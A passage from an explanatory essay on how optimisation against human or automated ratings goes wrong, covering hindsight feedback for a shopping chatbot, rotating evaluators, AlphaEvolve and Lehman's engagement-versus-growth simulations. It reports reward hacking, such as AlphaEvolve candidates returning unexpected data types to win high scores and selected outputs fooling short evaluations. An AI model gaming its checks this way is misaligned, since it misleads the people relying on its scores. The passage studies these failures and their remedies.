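People rated the two chatbots almost equally until they found out what they had bought. This is good evidence that the timing of feedback matters, and using hindsight feedback barely reduced immediate appeal. The comparison with people didn't include the untrained chatbot, so we can't tell how much of the difference arose because immediate ratings made one chatbot worse and how much because hindsight ratings made the other better.

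The method suits shopping because a single fact determines whether the television meets the customer's need. It would be much harder to simulate whether she will still like a wallpaper next month. Liang and colleagues argue that the chatbot has no incentive to distort the simulation, even if it contains errors, because what the chatbot tells the customer doesn't change those errors. But a simulator that always overrates a product would still train the chatbot to recommend it. Liang and colleagues also accept that more complicated consequences, which unfold over many stages, would need a more flexible simulation.

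### Rotating evaluators and limiting selection

Rotating evaluators prevents a search from continually adapting to one group's quirks. Personal biases then partly cancel out, as they do when a developer averages several reward models, but shared biases still accumulate. Rotation also doesn't make value grow faster, because each evaluator's quirks still affect her own choices.

The evidence for rotating evaluators is mostly indirect. In the Game of Presence, actors became better at manipulating reactors once the researchers stopped the reactors from evolving, which suggests that a reward model should not stay fixed for long. Rotation has drawbacks, since new evaluators need time to learn the task and a reward model needs fresh human comparisons.

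Selecting less can reduce both shared and personal bias. Under the over-optimisation formula with the invented values used earlier, choosing the best of 15 answers already brought 89% of the possible gain. This remedy is easy to apply, but it loses real improvements if the company stops too soon. The company had gained 10 points of slow rating by generation 10, so stopping at generation 2 would have been a mistake. To find a sensible limit, it needs to collect some slow ratings.

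If the company starts breeding from the wallpapers that do best in the slow test, the search will begin to exploit that test too, favouring wallpapers that can fool people for five minutes. The company should therefore reserve some evaluators for a final check and keep their ratings out of the search.

### Criteria that need no human judgement

If no person judges the artifacts, selection can't reward them for misleading a person, which is why Harris recommends objective tests for self-designing AI systems. But Harris also shows that if an objective score only partly predicts what benefits people, and there is no limit to how bad an outcome can be, catastrophe remains possible even when the systems reach the highest score.

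Mathematics suits objective criteria about as well as any field. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes how 11 mathematicians used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves computer programs, in more than 2,300 experiments over three months. For each problem, the user supplies an evaluation function, which is code that scores every candidate and that the system can't change. One problem is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere without overlapping, and a computer can check any proposed arrangement.

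AlphaEvolve sometimes raised the score without solving the problem. For instance, a candidate program could return an unexpected type of data that caused the evaluation function to give it a high score. Checking by hand is slow, since one experiment can generate tens of thousands of programs, often thousands of lines long. Bäuerle and colleagues added a short test run before each long experiment and an AI critic that looks for known tricks of this kind. People no longer had to judge every candidate, but they still had to judge whether the evaluation function measured what they wanted.

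The wallpaper company could write a function that rejects pictures with poor contrast or illegible icons, but it would still need people to choose among the rest.

### Optimising for growth instead of engagement

Some researchers would change the goal as well as how people judge it. Joel Lehman, who helped develop novelty search, proposes that recommenders and similar systems should support people's growth instead of their engagement. *Machine Love* (Lehman, 2023) illustrates the problem with a simulated person who moves around a grid and has five needs, taken from the psychologist Abraham Maslow: physical needs, safety, belonging, esteem and self-actualisation (fulfilling one's potential). She always attends to her most basic unmet need, and each need slowly returns after she satisfies it.

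Each useful square on the grid has a *salience*, how strongly it attracts her, and a *replenishment rate*, how quickly it satisfies her need. In the supportive version, the more attractive squares also satisfy her faster. Lehman then added superstimuli for belonging, squares that attract her strongly but satisfy her slowly. She spent so long on them that her more basic needs returned before she could get to esteem or self-actualisation. In one typical run, she cycled through 75 minutes of work, 280 minutes of social media and a 75-minute meal. She met fewer needs on average when the superstimuli satisfied her more slowly.

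In a second experiment, Lehman started with the supportive grid and used an evolutionary algorithm to change the belonging squares to increase engagement. Engagement and the number of needs met rose together at first. Then the algorithm began filling the grid with superstimuli, and engagement kept rising while fewer needs were met, the same pattern as in the wallpaper log. When the algorithm instead selected for needs met, engagement also rose.

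These results follow fairly directly from the rules of the simulation, as Lehman acknowledges. They show how selection for engagement could slow a person's development, but they don't show how often it does. The argument doesn't require Maslow's theory to be correct, since Lehman uses it only as a simple example of a richer account of what people need.

A real recommender can't look up someone's needs on a grid, so Lehman had an early OpenAI language model judge from a log of the simulated person's activities, as a thoughtful friend might, whether she was growing. Changing the grid to make this judgement more favorable led her to meet more needs than she had even in the original supportive version.

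One might object that this is paternalistic, because it would impose a language model's general standard for how people should live on someone who is happy living otherwise. In Lehman's own simulation, for example, some simulated people had found a supportive creative community on social media, but the language model wrongly assessed them as not flourishing, based only on the hours they spent there.

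Lehman replies that each person should judge what counts as growth for her, so the system should ask her. A language model that interviewed the simulated people about their experience could reliably distinguish those who benefited from social media from those who felt addicted to it. Lehman adds that users should be able to correct the system, opt out, or ideally replace its idea of growth with their own, and that no single idea of growth should dominate.

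This answers much of the objection, but the interviews were an easy test. Another language model played the users, and the addicted ones readily said they felt overwhelmed and inadequate. Real people may not know that an app is bad for them, or may not want to admit it. A search could also exploit their answers, as it can any other rating. A system that keeps whatever makes people say they are growing could end up producing flattering personal milestones and little growth, so it would need the same slow checks as the wallpapers.

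Growth may also be the wrong goal for much of what people enjoy. A woman who watches a silly dating programme every week isn't developing her potential during that hour, and doesn't want to. A system that aimed at considered value wouldn't try to change her viewing as long as she was still glad to have watched the programme, but one that aimed at growth might keep suggesting documentaries.
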